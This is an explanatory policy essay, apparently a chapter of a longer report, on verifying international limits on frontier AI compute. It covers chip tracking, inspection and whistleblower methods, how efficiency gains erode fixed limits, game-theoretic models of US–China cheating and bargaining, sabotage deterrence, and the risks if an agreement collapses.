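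## Whether limits can be verified and rivals would keep them

A shared limit protects people only if someone notices when a developer breaks it. Governments that distrust each other will want evidence they can check for themselves. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as the ability to attest to what another party has done, such as how large a training run was or which safety tests the developer carried out.

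*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work matches its description and rule out undeclared work on both known and hidden chips.

| Method | What it can detect | How someone could evade it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Who bought advanced chips | Smuggling, front companies and resale | Available, with large gaps |
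| Site inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | Moving chips between visits | Ready to use |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | Small or disguised sites | Ready to use for large sites |
| Power meters and other sensors inside a site | Computing that the owner has not declared | Disguising forbidden work as permitted work | Needs research |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the chips are doing the declared work | Hiding data in permitted traffic | Parts exist, but not a proven system |
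| Security features inside chips | Which programs a chip has run | Tampering, or a flaw planted by the maker | Basic versions are common; none is secure enough for a treaty |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | A small, loyal team | Ready to use |

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, propose tracking each one from the factory to a monitored data centre. This is practical because so few companies can make them. For example, only three produce the high-speed memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of factories.

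Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Epoch AI has located only 15% of the chips in specific buildings, though it used public sources and looked only for large sites. Governments can demand customs records and company accounts, so they should be able to locate more. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to its AI 2040 scenario. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's researchers acknowledge that they disagreed about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

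Even if China hid only 1.5% of its 1.1 million chips, the roughly 17,000 hidden chips could matter. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in training, together they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in six months. Under AI 2040's Plan A, authorised projects would keep improving with far more chips, and AI 2040 calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. MIRI's draft treaty would leave less room for error, because the same hidden chips could complete a hundred training runs at the treaty's limit in six months while everyone who obeyed it made no progress.

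Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. A smaller site may look like an ordinary warehouse. Yet 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit in about three days, and the treaty's threshold for monitoring is only 16 chips. Governments would have to rely mostly on sales records and informants to enforce that threshold.

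Scher and colleagues doubt that software could replace this search. A software update can make a chip report its location, but an owner who wants to hide the chip can refuse to install the update. They therefore propose that inspectors first find the chips and then monitor them in person.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar looks for checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. One new idea is to choose chips at random and require their owner to send them back at short notice. If an owner had secretly passed on 5% of its chips, sixty random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the owner had bought ten thousand or a million. The notice must be too short for the owner to retrieve a chip it has passed on.

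### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors could count every chip in a building and still not know what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that governments could begin physical inspections now, but that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring would require instruments.

Baker and colleagues describe how instruments could check a data centre without revealing its secrets to a rival. The owner declares the program, model and data for each job, and devices on the cables copy some of the traffic between chips. The inspector then picks random pieces of the job and reruns them on a small, separate group of computers that both governments have examined. If the results differ from the recorded traffic, the owner ran something else. Power meters help estimate the site's total computing. If the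 declared jobs account for only 80% of that total, the owner has to explain the rest.

The slow connections that inspectors could require under MIRI's draft would add another obstacle. For a model with a trillion parameters of one byte each, a full training update would take about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second, and training normally needs many thousands of updates. A long written answer would take a fraction of a second to send. Developers can compress the updates and send them less often, so slow connections would hinder training without making it impossible.

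Security features inside the chips could give the fullest view, but each government would have to trust the company that made them. China and the United States would each suspect hidden flaws in the other's chips. Baker and colleagues say that checking a finished chip against its published design still needs research. Devices outside the chip avoid some of this distrust because the two sides can build and examine them together.

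The cost looks modest. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the initial cost of taps inside a data centre at 0.2% to 1.5% of the total. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives a similar range of 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre, plus several billion dollars for the first equipment.

Time is a bigger obstacle. *AI 2040* estimates that the technology will take one or two years to prepare. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), verification of data centres is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get around the chip and cable methods until researchers make substantial progress. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that government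 and industry build a fully verifiable data centre, which would show whether the pieces work together.

An agreement signed next year would therefore have to begin with people on site. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten would use the rule in MIRI's draft that owners must switch off chips whose work nobody can verify. The rule would protect the limit but shut off services that customers and hospitals use, so governments would be reluctant to apply it on suspicion alone.

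### Asking the people who work there

Verification through whistleblowers requires no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also extend the asylum MIRI proposes for whistleblowers to their families, since a government running a secret project could threaten relatives who stayed behind.

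A large conspiracy is hard to keep secret. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a project, the chance of at least one report would be over 99%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government would choose its most loyal staff and tell each of them as little as possible, which would lower both figures. AI makes secret projects easier to hide, because work that once needed hundreds of engineers may soon need only a few people to supervise AI agents.

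Inspectors could also interview researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Lie detectors would add little for now. The CIA requires its employees to take lie detector tests, but scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. A suspicious answer could still help inspectors decide where to look next.

Baker and colleagues want several of these methods to operate at once, so that a cheat who evades one could still be caught by the others. They also warn that verification could leak secrets and centralise power. For example, whoever controls a system that can switch off a rival's chips might be tempted to misuse it, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

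### Why a fixed limit weakens

Even a perfectly enforced limit on computing weakens as better algorithms make training more efficient. Kaplan thinks such improvements have contributed more than anything else to recent progress. If training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, then after *n* years a run at a fixed limit *L* can achieve what once took:

L × gⁿ operations

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 for *g*, the factor by which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put it at about 6. At that rate, a fixed limit on computation would, after two years, allow systems that originally required 36 times the limit.

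| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 | 9 | 27 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 6 | 36 | 216 | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 60 | 3,600 | 216,000 | 1.1 years |

A hundredfold gain in efficiency would bring a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train within MIRI's limit. That would take about four years at MIRI's estimate of a threefold gain each year, but faster progress could shorten it to little more than one.

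Governments could keep lowering the limit so that it allows no more ability than before. After two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, they would have to cut a limit of 10²⁶ operations to about 2.8 × 10²⁴. Each cut would bring smaller sites under the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail first, because small sites are harder to tell apart from other buildings and there are many more buildings to check. Monitoring known chips would be less affected, since inspectors watch each chip whatever the limit is. *The Closing Window* warns that a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and controlling computing would then no longer work.

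A limit on training also misses improvements that come from using more computing afterwards. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls this a separate loophole, because the model becomes more capable without further training. Regulators could instead set a threshold for unusually heavy use, but that threshold would also weaken as models became able to do more with each operation.

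### Would limits on research help?

MIRI's draft would restrict research for this reason, but inspectors would struggle to catch small experiments. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind the recent models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every cluster of that size.

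Inspectors have a better chance of detecting larger experiments. Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a big one, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at large scale. Somebody trying to develop more advanced AI would therefore eventually need more chips, and probably experienced colleagues too.

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce research limits or make violations less likely. Inspectors could work full-time at AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI could search a company's code for forbidden training methods and report only violations, which would protect the company's other secrets. Officials could pose as recruiters for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join one. Several of these ideas are untested, and Scher acknowledges that some might prove undesirable.

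Even an imperfect ban could slow progress by making the work illegal. Scher's informal guess is that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. If effort fell to 10% and the rate of progress fell in proportion, the 36-fold gain would take 20 years instead of two. With the same cut, the gain would take about six years if the rate depended on the square root of effort, because the remaining researchers concentrated on the best ideas. Both estimates assume that people do the research. One stolen model running in many copies could replace much of the lost effort, but governments could monitor AIs doing research much more closely than human researchers without violating anybody's rights.

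Plan A allows more research in exchange for openness. In an online discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, one critic argued that publishing discoveries would speed up the development of an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic wanted to require a security clearance for advanced work and make sharing it a crime. Kokotajlo answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, though he was open to stricter rules if governments would support them.

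Another participant asked what would happen if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm. Secrecy would keep it from terrorists, but the two governments best able to cheat could still run it covertly. Publishing it would make it available to everyone. The critic conceded that either outcome would be very dangerous and defended secrecy mainly as a way to delay the discovery.

### Two governments that might both cheat

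Suppose the United States and China agree on a limit that inspectors cannot check. The table reuses the invented values from the stag hunt, with racing alone worth 12. It lists the American result first.

| | China keeps the limit | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States keeps the limit** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **The United States races** | 12, 0 | 6, 6 |

Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 6, although both would have preferred 10.

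Inspection changes this result even if it is imperfect. Suppose there is a probability *d* that inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing as well. The cheat then gets 6 instead of 12, and keeping the limit is better when:

12(1 − d) + 6d < 10

This holds if *d* is more than one in three. But if a government expected superintelligence to let it dominate the world, and valued that at 30 instead of 12, inspectors would need to catch more than 83% of cheats. Detection would deter cheating only if it came before the cheat had won.

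The values also depend on whether anyone can control the winning AI. If racing had a 50% chance of destroying everything a country valued, the value of racing alone would fall from 12 to 6, and the value of both racing would fall from 6 to 3. Each country would then want to keep the limit as long as it expected the other to do so. Rendall and colleagues think both governments should worry about losing control of the AI, as well as about losing the race or starting a war. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race could push China into racing too.

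### China's computing gap and export controls

China would start a race with far fewer chips. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million frontier AI chips to China, less than 6% of the world's total, but it counts chips by owner and so leaves out any that Chinese companies rent abroad. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

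The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in hardware, about six months by Scher and colleagues' estimate. Better algorithms and copying can partly make up for missing hardware. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing the United States would also slow China. That would give the United States a reason to regulate its own companies without waiting for a treaty.

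American export controls help maintain the hardware gap. Avellar calls them indispensable for shaping frontier AI but stresses that they depend on enforcement. The controls may also make China more willing to negotiate an agreement, because a country that is losing has more to gain from an enforced tie. But they give Chinese companies a reason to smuggle chips and build their own factories, which makes the chips harder to trace.

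Better verification could ease this conflict. Baker and colleagues note that American export controls on chips apply to more than a dozen countries and block harmless uses along with military ones. If sellers could prove how customers used the chips, the United States might permit some of the sales it now blocks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that the same checks could later support an international agreement. China could test them at a few sites before accepting them everywhere.

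### A sure share or a chance of everything

Suppose China thinks it has a 20% chance of winning the race to superintelligence, and the United States offers it a guaranteed 20% share of the power that superintelligence will bring. Both options give China the same power on average, but it should prefer the guarantee if the first part of that power is worth more to it than the last. For example, a government might care more about survival and independence than about ruling other continents.

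Economists can represent this preference by valuing a share at its square root. The guaranteed share and the gamble are then worth:

√0.20 ≈ 0.45

0.20 × √1 = 0.20

The guarantee is worth more than twice as much. In general, a guaranteed share *s* is better than a chance *p* of winning everything when s > p². China, with a 20% chance of winning, should accept any share above 4%. The United States, with an 80% chance, should accept any share above 64%. Any split that gives China between 4% and 36% would leave both better off than racing.

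However, the argument fails if the two governments are too optimistic. If the United States puts its chances at 95% and China puts its own at 50%, they will demand shares of at least 90% and 25%, which add up to more than 100%. Rendall and colleagues warn that rivals could easily disagree in this way.

Some leaders may think that anything short of dominance means eventual defeat, and they would prefer the gamble. If a share of power were worth its square instead of its square root, a guaranteed 20% share would be worth only 0.04, while a 20% chance of total power would be worth 0.20.

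### Why the winner might break the bargain

Even a bargain that both sides want may not last. China would accept its 20% while it could still threaten to race. If the United States then built superintelligence first, it could keep everything, because China could no longer make that threat. The political scientist James Fearon described this kind of problem in 1995, in which a declining country may fight now because its rival cannot credibly promise to be generous later.

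In the square-root example, the bargain is better for China than the gamble only if China thinks the United States is more than about 45% likely to honour it. If that probability is *h*, and China expects to get nothing if the United States breaks the bargain, the offer is worth 0.45*h*, compared with 0.20 for the gamble.

China would have more reason to trust an arrangement that left it with power of its own, such as chips on its territory or a switch that could stop American data centres. Plan A includes both rival-controlled switches and data centres in third countries. Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, but China would first have to verify that the AI would enforce the bargain against the government that built it.

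### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to restrain the leader in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any country that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start with secret cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It requires no trust, because each government holds back for fear of being sabotaged.

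The paper claims that this already describes relations between the major powers, since frontier training takes place in large, visible buildings that are hard to defend. It also recommends making the arrangement more stable. Governments could build data centres far from cities, agree on which projects are acceptable and allow AI-assisted inspections. They would also keep AI chips away from terrorists and strengthen their own chip industries.

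Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that the threat of intervention by a rival already deters governments from building superintelligence. A government will hold back only if it believes that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, will notice the project and will risk a war to stop it. Countries have often failed to act against more obvious dangers. North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to prevent it from getting nuclear weapons.

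Mowshowitz also questions what sabotage would achieve. Developers keep backups, and an attack might delay them by only a few months. If the United States led China by six months and lost three, it would still be ahead, and it would probably respond by hiding or defending its next data centre. Human saboteurs may also become less useful as AI takes over more of the work and checks it for errors.

Deterrence could still strengthen a treaty, because a country has less reason to start a secret project if it knows the project may be attacked. But the threat depends on the same knowledge that inspectors would provide. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is training a dangerous model may attack a harmless project or let a dangerous one finish, and verification would make both mistakes less likely. Rapid progress in algorithms through many small improvements would be especially hard to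 deter, since there might be no single event that justified an attack and no large building to hit.

### If the agreement ends

Inspectors can reveal cheating, but they cannot stop a government from openly leaving an agreement. In 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026. *Introducing Plan A* uses these cases to argue that governments should expect an AI agreement to last a decade or two at most, and should use the time to solve alignment.

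A broken agreement could leave the world in more danger than no agreement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that countries would have kept building data centres during Plan A's slowdown. If they then resumed the race with far more chips, AI could improve much faster than it would have in the original race. This would add little danger in the view of someone who already thought the original race was almost certain to kill everyone, but someone who put that risk at 10% and expected a shortage of computing power to keep progress slow could reasonably conclude that Plan A had made matters much worse.

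Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction is meant to prevent this by returning both countries to roughly where they started. That would work only if each government could reach the other's new data centres and neither had hidden or moved many chips before leaving the agreement. A halt that also stopped the production of new chips would leave less to destroy, but people would give up more of the benefits of AI in the meantime. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%.
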